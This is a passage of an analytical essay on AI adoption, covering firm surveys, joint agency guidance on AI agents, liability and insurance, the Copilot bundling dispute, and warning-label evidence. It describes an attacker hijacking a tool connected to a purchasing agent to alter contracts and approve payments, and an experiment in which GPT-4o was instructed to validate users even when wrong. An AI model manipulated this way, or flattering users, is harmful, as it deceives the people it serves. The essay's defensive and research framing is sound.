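Many organizations use little or no AI. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32%, because large firms are more likely to use AI. These nationally representative figures are much lower than vendors' surveys would suggest.

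Businesses have not been adopting AI much faster than they planned to. According to TechInformed, a working paper from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis compared firms' expectations with what they reported six months later. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. In 2023, adoption grew more slowly than firms expected. This may suggest that competition is not forcing many firms into hasty decisions, since such pressure might push adoption above what firms had planned. But some firms may have changed their minds in each direction, which the totals would not show, and firms may already have allowed for competition in their plans.

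Many small firms probably see little use for AI, so a low rate of use is not always a sign of caution. Security teams are a better test of caution because they know the hazards well and have tasks that agents could do. In research by the security company Flashpoint, 25% of security teams were actively using AI agents for defense, 20% were running a closed pilot, 35% were considering adoption within one to two years, and 20% had no plans. One respondent told the researchers that "an agent that's confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow" (Palmer, 2026, *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*).

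Security teams that use AI usually keep a person in charge. In a survey by Darktrace, which sells AI security products, 14% of security professionals said AI could act independently in their security operations, including taking some steps to fix a problem. Another 70% said it needed human approval to act. This is compatible with the 70% in Zorz's article who let AI do more than they did a year earlier, since a company can let an agent sort support tickets without letting it disconnect a server. Executives were slightly more likely than others to think their AI had high autonomy, at 18%, so surveys of senior managers may overstate how much freedom agents have.

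Adoption varies widely between companies. In Cyberhaven's data, 71.4% of employees used generative AI at the companies with the highest adoption and 2.5% at the most cautious ones, with a median of 33.4%. If companies were under strong pressure to keep up, these differences should be smaller, at least among direct competitors. But some of the variation comes from differences between industries, and the data don't show whether the cautious companies are losing business to the others.

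### Official guidance on agents

On May 1, 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint advice for organizations that build or use AI agents. The American agencies were the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests considering whether a repetitive task is necessary before automating it.

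The agencies illustrate the danger with an invented organization that lets an agent handle purchasing. To avoid friction, the organization gives it wide access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only when it installs the agent. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The attack takes longer to discover because the logs show only a trusted agent's actions and look normal.

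To prevent this, the agencies want organizations to give agents the least access their tasks require and to check permissions again each time an agent acts. A person should approve any action that would do serious damage or be hard to undo, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. Organizations should state in their policies who owns the risk and who is legally accountable. Until security practices mature, the agencies advise putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

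Limiting an agent to low-risk tasks and having staff approve important actions is sound advice, but a company that follows it will save less than $400 a month. Approval also works only if staff read what they approve, and getting people to do so is a known problem with approval prompts in coding tools.

The agencies also recommend starting with limited access and expanding it as the organization gains experience. This could produce the drift that Vaughan described if the organization treats each month without an incident as a reason to grant another permission. Alongside this gradual expansion, the agencies recommend continuous evaluation and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red teaming gives the organization evidence about attacks without waiting for a real one.

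The guidance is not binding, but Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, tells organizations to anticipate rising compliance expectations and build "defensible records of risk mitigation." Keeping such records might lead a company to take real precautions, or it might mainly protect the company in court. The surveys from October and November suggest that weak controls remained common months after the guidance appeared, but they do not compare the same people's answers to the same questions before and after it, so they cannot show whether it had any effect.

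### Liability and insurance

Liability can bring a firm's decision closer to what is good for everyone affected. If the customers in the example could always recover their $15,000 from the firm, it would bear the full $20,000 loss and its break-even probability would return to 2%. If they recovered it only half the time, the firm's expected loss from an attack would be $12,500 and its break-even probability would be 3.2%.

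Recovery may be difficult because customers have to find out what happened. The agencies describe a payment error that results from a chain of decisions by several agents, with logs so fragmented that nobody can tell which one caused it. According to an article on AIhub, the usual legal methods for finding fault assume human actors and traceable causes, and there is an "accountability vacuum" around agents. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) examines whether developers and deployers should be liable for harm they could not fully anticipate. Nandakumara is more confident, and told Zorz that regulators and courts have consistently held the organization that switched on an agent responsible for what it does.

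Even if the organization is liable, the person who approved the agent may not expect to suffer for it. When ISACA asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm, 28% of respondents named the board or executives, 18% the head of information or technology, and 13% the head of information security. Another 20% did not know. Nandakumara thinks the business leader who approved the use should answer for the outcome, and security staff should answer for the limits on the agent. This would give the sales manager in the table a reason to consider the outcome as well as a $500 bonus. According to Nandakumara, financial regulators in Britain and Australia already expect firms to name a person accountable for AI outcomes.

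Insurance can weaken or strengthen the effect of liability. If the firm is liable for the whole $20,000 but its policy covers everything above the first $2,000, the break-even probability rises from 2% to 20%, provided the premium doesn't depend on whether the firm uses agents. If the policy excludes losses caused by AI, the break-even probability returns to 2%, so an exclusion should make a well-informed firm more careful. An insurer could also raise the premium to cover the risk. At a 3% monthly chance of a loss, the expected payout is 0.03 × $18,000, or $540 a month, and an increase of that size would outweigh the $400 saving. At a 1% chance, the increase would be $180, and the agent would still be worth using.

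There seems to be no good evidence yet on whether liability or insurers' exclusions have changed which AI tools companies approve. Lawyers and other professionals told Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues that liability affected their own use of AI, but those were individual decisions. Evidence from cybersecurity in general is discouraging. Interviews for the British breaches survey suggested that a series of high-profile attacks had made cyber risk a higher priority for companies, but insurance and staff training increased little overall, according to WiredGov's *Government publish the cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*. Researchers could learn more by comparing financial firms that must name a responsible person with similar firms that need not. If personal accountability matters, the first group should give AI agents fewer permissions and reject more of them.

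## The view that sellers make the bundle hard to refuse

Parents, managers and business owners can choose only among the products that sellers offer. Someone who wants a word processor without an AI assistant may find that nobody sells one, or may not learn that one exists because the seller doesn't mention it. If this is common, adoption figures reflect what sellers offer as much as what buyers want. Warning people about a hazard will then do little good unless they also have an alternative.

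### Why bundling pays

Suppose a seller has an office suite and an AI assistant, and can supply extra copies of either at no cost. Two buyers value the products differently, and the assistant's hazard costs each of them 4.

| | Suite | Assistant before the hazard | Assistant after the hazard | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer A | 10 | 3 | −1 | 9 |
| Buyer B | 8 | 5 | 1 | 9 |

If the seller offers the products separately, its best prices are 8 for the suite, which both buyers will pay, and 1 for the assistant, which only B will pay, so it earns 17. If it sells them only as a package, both buyers will pay 9 and it earns 18. Buyer A knowingly accepts an assistant worth less than nothing to A because the suite is worth having anyway.

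The economist George Stigler used this logic in *United States v. Loew's Inc.* (1963) to explain why film distributors sold popular and unpopular films together. Selling a package earns more than selling the items separately when the buyers who most want one item care least about the other, because buyers then differ less in what they would pay for the package than in what they would pay for each item. If A valued the suite at 8 and B valued it at 10, the package would be worth 7 to A and 11 to B. The seller could earn at most 14 from the package, by selling it to both at 7, and would earn more by selling the products separately.

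If the package comes with a switch that turns the assistant off and removes the hazard, it is worth 10 to A. The seller can still charge both buyers 9, so the switch costs it nothing. But if the seller also offers the suite alone for 8, A will buy that instead, and the seller will be back to earning 17. This suggests that sellers will be fairly willing to include off switches but reluctant to advertise cheaper versions without the assistant.

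The seller's interest in safety depends on what buyers know. Without the hazard, the package would be worth 13 to each buyer and would earn the seller 26 instead of 18. If buyers know about the hazard, the seller should therefore be willing to spend up to 8 to remove it. But if buyers have never heard of the hazard, they will already pay 13 for a package that is worth only 9 to them. The seller gains nothing by making the product safer, and loses 8 if they find out.

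### What earlier sellers did

Tobacco companies faced this incentive in the 1950s, when research began to link smoking to lung cancer. The heads of the largest American companies met in New York in December 1953 to plan a response. The next month they published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in more than 400 newspapers, which said there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and promised to pay for research. An executive at Brown & Williamson wrote privately in 1969 that "doubt is our product". The company's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, had written in an internal memo in 1963 that it was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". Yet in 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

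In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler found that tobacco companies had deceived the public for decades about the disease and addiction that smoking causes, including by promoting low-tar cigarettes as healthier. She also found that they had designed cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine to create and sustain addiction. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009.

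It is harder to say how many people smoked because of the deception. Viscusi's finding that smokers overestimated the risk of lung cancer suggests the companies had failed to hide that danger, at least by the 1980s, when American cigarette packs had carried warnings for about twenty years. The companies may have been more successful at hiding the risk of addiction, which Slovic thought young smokers failed to foresee.

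The evidence on the effect of marketing is better for OxyContin, a slow-release opioid painkiller that Purdue Pharma launched in 1996. Abby Alpert and colleagues studied this effect in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (2022). At the time of the launch, five states, including California, New York and Texas, required doctors to prescribe such drugs on three-part forms, one copy of which went to a state agency. Purdue's market research found that doctors in these states were reluctant to prescribe OxyContin, and court documents suggest that the company marketed it less there.

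In the years after the launch, OxyContin distribution was more than 50% lower in those five states than elsewhere. The five had higher rates of overdose deaths than other states before 1996, but lower rates soon afterward. Their death rates then grew more slowly for two decades, even though all five had dropped the forms by 2004. The reversal makes it unlikely that these states just had fewer people at risk. However, the forms would have discouraged some prescriptions even if Purdue had marketed the drug heavily, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effects of marketing and paperwork.

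Purdue also misled doctors. In 2007 its affiliate, the Purdue Frederick Company, pleaded guilty to a federal felony and admitted that employees had promoted OxyContin as less addictive than other painkillers. The case shows how a seller can spread a harmful product, but it is a poor example of people accepting a risk they knew about, because many patients were prescribed the drug by doctors who had heard it was safer.

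Courts have only recently begun to decide whether social media companies are liable for addictive design. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood. Her lawyers blamed features such as endless scrolling and autoplaying videos rather than other users' posts. The jury awarded her $6 million, including punitive damages. Both companies disputed the verdict, and Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. That same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, but that case was more about whether Meta had misled the public on children's safety than about addictive design.

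The Los Angeles jury decided only one person's case. Allcott and colleagues' estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use is a better guide to typical users, though they did not separate the effect of features such as endless scrolling from that of the posts' appeal.

### Microsoft 365 and Copilot

The clearest dispute over an AI bundle concerns Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel. In October 2024, Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the Personal and Family plans in Australia and raised their prices. A year later, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued, alleging that Microsoft had misled roughly 2.7 million customers whose subscriptions renewed automatically. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, the Personal plan rose 45%, from A$109 to A$159 a year,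 and the Family plan rose 29%, from A$139 to A$179.

The ACCC's main complaint is that Microsoft did not mention the "Classic" plan, which let existing subscribers keep the old price without Copilot, when it announced the changes. The ACCC alleges that the announcements, a blog post and two emails, gave subscribers the impression that they had to accept Copilot and the new price or cancel. Subscribers saw the Classic plan only after they selected "Cancel subscription" and went on to the next page. In its court filing, the *Concise Statement* (2025), the ACCC alleges that Microsoft hid the plan deliberately to increase the uptake of Copilot, "which Microsoft US knew many consumers were sceptical of".

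Microsoft (2025) apologized within two weeks and acknowledged that it could have been clearer about the plan without AI. It emailed subscribers describing both plans and offered to refund the price difference to those who switched to Classic by the end of 2025. The ACCC welcomed this but continued to seek penalties, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes to 2.7 million misled users*.

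Microsoft has since filed a defense, which the law firm Maddocks describes in *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026). The company admits that neither the blog post nor the emails mentioned the Classic plan. It argues that subscribers pay for software that keeps changing, so adding Copilot was a normal update, and that Classic was a temporary offer meant to keep customers who were about to leave. It also points out that the emails told subscribers how to manage their subscriptions and that a blog post in January 2025 did mention Classic. Maddocks expects these arguments to face "real headwinds", because an email that sets out a customer's choices can mislead by omitting a cheaper one. The court does not seem to have ruled yet, so the claims that Microsoft broke the law and hid the plan on purpose remain allegations.

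Microsoft's conduct fits the bundling example fairly well. According to Maddocks, subscribers could turn Copilot off from January 2025. Microsoft lost no subscription revenue when they did, as long as they kept paying the new price, but each subscriber who moved to Classic saved between A$40 and A$60 a year, depending on the plan and on whether they paid monthly. If all 2.7 million renewed at the higher price, Microsoft would collect roughly A$110 million to A$160 million more a year, although some of them presumably wanted Copilot and would have paid for it anyway. For each breach, the court can impose a penalty of up to A$50 million or three times the benefit, whichever is greater. If it cannot determine the benefit, the limit can rise to 30% of the company's turnover during the breach.

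Neither Microsoft nor the ACCC seems to have published the most useful number, which would be how many people switched once Microsoft told them about both plans. iTnews' *M365 portal buckling as demand for Copilot refunds soar* reported high demand for refunds and complaints from customers who had been refused one. Even an exact count of switches would be hard to interpret, because a customer might have switched to get the refund rather than to avoid AI.

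Microsoft's *Productivity and Business Processes* reports that revenue from the consumer version of the service grew by 33%, while the number of subscribers grew by 7%. Revenue per subscriber therefore rose by about 24%. This suggests that a large share of customers paid the higher price, but the figure also includes new customers, who could not buy Classic, and people who chose the more expensive Premium plan.

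Far fewer customers have Copilot where Microsoft sells it separately. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 Subscribers 2026* (2026) calculates that about 6.6% of paid Microsoft 365 business accounts also have a paid Copilot license. This doesn't show that most home users would refuse Copilot too, because the business license costs US$30 a month, whereas the price of the American Personal plan rose by about US$30 a year, and that plan includes only a limited version of Copilot.

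The Italian Competition Authority (2026) also opened an investigation in June, over concerns that Microsoft had moved customers to the more expensive plan by default without making it clear enough that AI had been added. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) followed in July. In the UK, the Personal plan costs £84.99 a year with Copilot and £59.99 without it, according to The Next Web's *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (2026). On its case page, *Microsoft* (2026), the CMA cautions that it has made no finding and that nobody should assume Microsoft broke the law.

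These regulators are asking whether customers knew what they were paying for and what else they could buy. None of them claims that Copilot is dangerous. The cases are evidence that a seller can offer a version without AI and still leave most customers unaware of it, but they provide little evidence of how many customers would choose that version to avoid a hazard.

### Meta AI in WhatsApp

Meta has put its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp. In 2025 it also changed the terms for businesses that use WhatsApp, which the European Commission feared would keep other companies' AI assistants off the service. Meta then offered to admit its rivals for a fee, but the Commission considered the fee too high for them to stay in business. On June 9, 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore their access (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Access had to be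 free, and Meta had five working days to comply (The Straits Times, 2026, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*).

Meta said it would appeal the order, which it called "regulatory overreach", and objected that some of the world's largest companies would get free use of a product that many European businesses pay for. The Commission published its full decision in October. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fees had restored meaningful access.

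The order is an interim measure to prevent damage to competition during the investigation, and it can last until June 2029. The Commission has found that Meta's policy risked irreparable harm to the market, but it has not made a final decision on whether Meta broke the law.

The order also deals with only part of the bundle. It lets WhatsApp users pick a different assistant, which helps those who distrust Meta. But it doesn't give anyone a version of WhatsApp without Meta AI, and a rival chatbot may flatter its users just as much. Italy's antitrust regulator addressed bundling more directly in July 2025, when it opened a case over whether Meta had abused its market power by placing Meta AI in WhatsApp without users asking for it. Users who dislike this cannot easily leave, because their friends and family would have to switch apps too.

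### The sellers' reply

Sellers can answer that an AI tool is often useful because it is integrated with other software. An assistant outside the word processor can use only the text the user pastes into it, while one inside can work on the whole document. An agent can't answer email without access to it. In the example, suppose building the assistant into the suite makes it worth 2 more to each buyer. It is then worth 1 to A even after subtracting the hazard, so A is better off with it. Some buyers who think they don't want an assistant may also find it useful after trying it.

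The value of integration is a good reason to build an assistant into a product, but a weaker reason to make it compulsory. Microsoft integrated Copilot into its office programs and still offered a plan without it. If customers value integration as much as sellers believe, most of them should choose the integrated version when they can see both.

The second part of the reply is that two versions cost more to maintain than one. The seller has to test both, and a security flaw in the code they share may need two fixes. A version with few users is also likely to get less attention from engineers. Microsoft told Australian subscribers that Classic would get regular security updates but might not get new features. It says in its defense that it always meant to discontinue the plan.

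Whether a separate version is worth the cost depends largely on how many people want it. If maintaining one costs $5 million a year and 100,000 people use it, the cost is $50 per person, which may be more than they would pay to avoid the hazard. With a million users, it falls to $5 each. Outsiders mostly don't know sellers' costs, so the argument is hard to check. It is least convincing when the seller already maintains the separate version, as Microsoft did, because telling customers about it costs very little.

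No seller can yet remove some hazards, such as prompt injection, so it makes little sense to accuse Meta or OpenAI of holding back a safe version. Both companies have also disclosed the problem publicly, whereas the tobacco companies refused for decades to disclose the dangers of smoking. Millions of people set up a Muse agent even though they could have kept using a word processor without one, so it is hard to explain their choice by saying that they had no way to refuse.

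Still, sellers decide how much access an agent asks for and whether it is on by default. OpenAI, for example, could have left Dots off in ChatGPT Enterprise until a customer turned them on.

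## Whether warnings change use

Warnings are a useful test of the four explanations because they give people information without changing the product, its price or its settings. Suppose Meta showed Muse users a notice about attacks on agents. Users might notice it (attention), come to think an attack more likely (belief), plan to use the agent less (intention), and then use it less (behavior). Many studies measure only one or two of these outcomes, and a warning with a large effect on attention can have almost no effect on behavior. If 60% of users read the notice, half of those readers change their minds about the risk, half of those decide to cut down, and half of those do so, only 7.5% of users will use the agent less.

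If adopters make a reasonable trade, a warning should change their behavior only when it raises their estimate of the risk above their break-even point. The business owner in the earlier example should use the agent as long as the monthly chance of a loss is below 2%. A warning that triples the owner's estimate from 0.5% to 1.5% should therefore not change the decision, but one that raises it from 1.5% to 2.5% should lead the owner to stop using the agent.

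If adopters underestimate the risk, correcting them should reduce use. The form of the warning may matter, since people who judge risk by feeling should respond more to a frightening picture than to a statistic. Warnings should have less effect on people with present bias, people whom sellers have left without an alternative, and people caught in a trap, like the parents who believed the risk information but offered almost as much as before.

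When people believe a warning but keep using the tool, there are several possible explanations. A drop in use after a warning is more informative, because it suggests that some people had not known about the hazard or had not been thinking about it when they chose the tool.

### Pictures on cigarette packs

Researchers know more about cigarette warnings than about warnings on any other product, but much of the evidence covers people's intentions rather than their behavior. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*, a meta-analysis of experiments, found that picture warnings were more effective than text warnings on 20 of 25 outcomes, including intentions to quit, but left the effect on smoking itself to future research.

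Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016) measured smoking in *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, a study of 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina. The smokers brought roughly eight days' worth of cigarettes to each weekly visit. For a randomly chosen half of them, staff covered the top half of the front and back of each pack with a picture of a harm caused by smoking and a short text. The others got one of the Surgeon General's existing text warnings on the side of each pack.

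Over four weeks, 40% of smokers with pictorial warnings tried to quit, stopping for at least a day, compared with 34% of those with text warnings. At the end, 5.7% of the pictorial group and 3.8% of the text group had not smoked for a week. The pictures also made smokers think more about the harms, feel more fear and disgust, talk more about quitting, and intend more strongly to quit. But the pictures did not change how likely smokers thought they were to suffer harm. *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*, a systematic review, summarizes a 2019 paper by Brewer and colleagues that likewise found almost no change in beliefs or attitudes.

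So the pictures changed smokers' behavior without changing their beliefs. This makes sense if Viscusi was right that smokers already thought smoking very dangerous, since they had little left to learn. The pictures seem to have worked by reminding smokers of the danger and making it unpleasant to think about. This fits poorly with the view that smokers had already weighed the harm, because someone who has done so shouldn't need a reminder. It doesn't quite fit the affect heuristic either, which predicts that stronger negative feelings will raise the perceived risk.

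The effect on quitting was small in absolute terms, with about 61 people quitting against 41. Smokers reported their own behavior to the researchers who paid them and put the pictures on their packs, so some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The trial also ended after four weeks, when many of those who had quit could still relapse.

A longer trial, reported in *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021), found no effect on how much people smoked. For three months, 357 daily smokers in San Diego who were not ready to quit bought cigarettes from the study's website in their usual packs, in plain olive packs, or in packs with Australian warning images such as a gangrenous foot. Smokers with the graphic packs liked their cigarettes less and thought more about quitting than those with their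 usual packs, but both groups cut down by about two cigarettes a day. Levels of cotinine, a chemical that nicotine leaves in saliva, also fell by similar amounts in the two groups, so the result doesn't depend only on what smokers reported.

Strong and colleagues' trial is too imprecise to refute the earlier one. After three months, 5.5% of the graphic group and 4.7% of the ordinary group had gone 30 days without a cigarette (about six people and five). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of their odds of quitting runs from 0.32 to 3.79, and Brewer and colleagues' estimate of 1.53 is well within it. Only about 60% of participants who received the study's packs got more than half of their cigarettes from them, which would have diluted any effect. Unlike the earlier trial, this one selected people who did not want to quit. Pictures may prompt smokers who are already considering quitting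 to try, and may do little for the rest.

National studies cover far more people, but the effect of warnings in them is hard to separate from that of other policies. Strong and colleagues cite a Canadian analysis that linked graphic warnings to lower smoking and a similar analysis of 60 countries that found no link. Popova, Massey and Giordano (2024), in *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention*, conclude that large pictures change behavior when countries combine them with plain packaging. They also point out that only 11.5% of American adults smoked in 2021, although lawsuits by tobacco companies had kept pictures off American packs and the text warnings dated from 1985. Taxes, smoke-free laws and public campaigns helped reduce smoking, so a large decline does not require pictures, though they might have made this one larger.

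### Warnings to doctors about opioids

A clinician who prescribes an opioid reads the warnings and makes the choice, but the patient bears most of the danger. Prescribing is therefore more like a company approving an AI agent than like a smoker buying cigarettes.

In 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration ordered boxed warnings, its most prominent kind, about combining opioids with benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives that includes Valium. Together the drugs can stop a person from breathing. Healio's *Opioid, benzodiazepine coprescription slightly declines after boxed warning* (2019) reports on a study by Victoria Zhang and colleagues, which found that by December 2017 about 316,000 fewer patients were receiving both drugs than expected from the trend before the warning, a relative fall of 17.9%.

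The warning may not deserve all the credit. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had published a guideline on opioids in March of the same year, and *Rates of Physician Coprescribing of Opioids and Benzodiazepines*, a study of 4.9 million patients, found small declines in joint prescribing after it. Doctors were also prescribing less of each drug. According to NEJM Journal Watch, annual opioid prescriptions fell by 23% in the four years after the warning, benzodiazepine prescriptions by 14%, and joint prescriptions by 42%. If doctors had cut each drug without regard to the other, joint prescriptions would have fallen by roughly

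1 − (0.77 × 0.86) ≈ 34%.

This calculation is crude because patients who take both drugs differ from other patients. But it suggests that general caution about each drug could explain much of the decline, leaving less of it to be explained by a warning about combining them.

Doctors once routinely gave children codeine, an opioid. Some children convert it to morphine unusually fast, and several of them had died after having their tonsils or adenoids removed. The FDA investigated in 2012 and then issued a boxed warning against giving children codeine after these operations, according to the University of Michigan's *Black box warning slows, but doesn't stop, codeine for kids*. The share of children who received codeine after the operations fell by 13.3 percentage points, though 5.1% still got it, according to JournalFeed's *Are We Still Prescribing Codeine for Kids?*, which summarizes a study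 of about 363,000 children.

The FDA later warned, in 2017 and 2018, against codeine for younger children and against codeine cough medicine for all minors. *Prescriptions for Codeine or Hydrocodone Cough and Cold Medications to US Children* (Chua and Conti, 2021) found no detectable change after either announcement. Prescriptions of codeine cough medicine to minors fell by 90% between 2014 and 2019, but they were already falling at a similar rate before the announcements. A simple before-and-after comparison would have credited the warnings with that decline. Chua and Conti suggest that doctors already knew about the danger.

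### Telling doctors about a death

Randomized trials of messages to clinicians avoid this problem, and most have been disappointing. Sacarny, Yokum and colleagues (2016), in *Medicare Letters To Curb Overprescribing Of Controlled Substances Had No Detectable Effect*, tested a letter to clinicians who prescribed far more of certain controlled drugs than their peers in the same state and specialty. They randomly assigned 1,518 such clinicians to receive the letter or not. The two groups' prescribing did not detectably differ over the next 90 days, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Reducing inappropriate prescribing of Schedule II substances in Medicare Part D*.

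Jason Doctor and colleagues got a better result in 2018 by writing to clinicians about a patient who had died. They identified 170 people in a California county who had died of overdoses involving prescription drugs, and 861 clinicians who had prescribed to them. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, received a letter signed by the county's chief deputy medical examiner. It gave the patient's name, address and age and offered advice on safer prescribing, in a tone meant to be supportive. NIH's *Learning about fatal opioid overdoses changes prescribing behavior* (2018) reports that over three months the clinicians who were sent the letter prescribed almost 10% fewer opioids than the others and were 7% less likely to start a new patient on them.

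Doctor, Stewart and colleagues (2023) found in *Effect of Prescriber Notifications of Patient’s Fatal Overdose on Opioid Prescribing* that the effect lasted, with a 7.1% difference in prescribing four to twelve months after the letters, though the confidence interval runs from 0.4% to 13.8%. Prescribing by clinicians who got no letter also fell by more than half over this period, so the letter added a little to a much larger decline.

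It isn't clear which part of the letter mattered. Clinicians often don't hear that a former patient has died, so the letter may have corrected a misjudgment that their own prescribing was safe. But Doctor and colleagues also mention awareness of being observed and an instruction from an authority, which could reduce prescribing without teaching clinicians anything about opioids. To separate these explanations, researchers could send the same notice from someone with no authority over the clinician, or ask clinicians before and after to estimate how many of their patients overdose.

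### Labels on social media

Warning labels on social media have become law faster than researchers have tested them. In June 2024, the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, called on Congress to require a label saying that social media is associated with significant mental health harms for adolescents. Congress has not done so, but several states have passed their own warning laws. Minnesota passed a law in 2025, due to take effect in July 2026, that requires users to acknowledge a mental health warning before they can continue to a platform. California's law, due to take effect in January 2027, requires platforms to show minors a warning when they first open an app each day, and again after three hours of use. New York adopted a law in December 2025 that applies to platforms with features such as autoplay and endless scrolling.

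Murthy supported the proposal with evidence from tobacco and with a survey in which 76% of Latino parents said a Surgeon General's warning would prompt them to limit or monitor their children's social media use. These parents were predicting their response to a hypothetical warning. No large randomized trial seems to have measured whether such labels reduce the time people spend on social media. Because the state laws take effect at different times, researchers could compare teenagers' use in states with and without labels, if courts uphold the laws. Tobacco companies have repeatedly blocked pictorial warnings in the United States by arguing that the warnings violate freedom of speech, and social media companies can make the same argument.

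Warnings may have only a modest effect. Students who stay on Instagram for fear of missing out would still miss out if they quit after reading a label. Those who keep scrolling because of poor self-control might benefit more from California's repeated warning, since it interrupts them while they use the app.

### Labeling a chatbot as a flatterer

The participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy had no warning that their chatbot would take their side. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a warning would protect people. The 2,610 participants had each been in a dispute, for example over excluding a person or interfering in somebody else's business. They discussed it in an eight-turn live chat with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's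 actions as reasonable and justified.

Everyone used the same chatbot, and only the banner above the chat differed. One group saw no banner. Another saw a basic disclosure, "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third read that the chatbot was AI and that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth saw this sycophancy warning plus a statement that such behavior had been shown to have "negative impacts on people's social relationships and well-being." The banners stayed visible throughout the conversation.

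The basic disclosure had no detectable effect, which is unsurprising because participants presumably knew they were talking to AI. The other two labels slightly changed what people thought of the chatbot. The table shows these differences in standard deviations (*d*), compared with the group that saw no banner.

| Outcome | Sycophancy warning | Sycophancy warning with impact |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
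| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of returning to it | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

An effect of 0.15 is hard to detect without a large sample. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the label would give a lower rating than a random person who did not about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. The label that mentioned impact also lowered the perceived quality of the answers by 0.14. Neither label made people feel less understood or cared for.

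Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels can change how people see a sycophantic chatbot without reducing its influence on them. The evidence that influence is not reduced is weaker than the title suggests. Before the experiment, the researchers decided to treat an effect as too small to matter only if its 95% confidence interval excluded improvements of 0.15 or more. For people's belief that they were in the right, the intervals extend to 0.19 and 0.20, so a meaningful improvement remains possible. For willingness to repair the conflict, the warning with impact meets the criterion, but the plain sycophancy warning narrowly misses it, with an interval that extends to 0.17. The estimated effects on people's belief that they were in the right are also not much smaller than those on perceived objectivity, which were statistically significant.

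Even so, any protection was slight. If ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, an improvement of 0.20 standard deviations would undo only 0.3 points of the roughly one-point effect that Cheng and colleagues found in live chats.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The label addresses people's considered opinion of the chatbot, but flattery may work by making them feel understood, and the label didn't change that feeling. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters others but doubt that it is flattering them, much as Slovic's smokers could expect to be among those who escape cancer. Or the label may make users wrongly feel that they understand the system and can correct for its bias.

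The experiment measured beliefs and intentions, but not whether participants went on to apologize to anyone or use a similar chatbot again. Participants had also agreed to complete the conversation, so they could not respond to the label by closing the chat or picking another chatbot, as they might with a warning on a real product. The closest measure of adoption was how likely participants said they were to return, which fell. If that intention carried over into behavior, labels would persuade a few people to stay away and do little for those who kept using the chatbot.

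### Other tests of AI disclaimers

The few other controlled tests of AI disclaimers had similar results. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Marvel and Ju in which warning labels did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions. They also cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson in AI literacy did not reduce people's reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations.

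*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports a small exploratory study by a high-school student. The 52 participants, mostly men with graduate degrees, rated short passages of advice about finance, medicine and AI. Some passages had no disclaimer, and others had one in a banner at the top or in small or bold type at the end. Placement did not significantly affect how much participants said the disclaimer had influenced them. In written comments, some took the admission that AI may be inaccurate as a sign of honesty, which raised their confidence in it.

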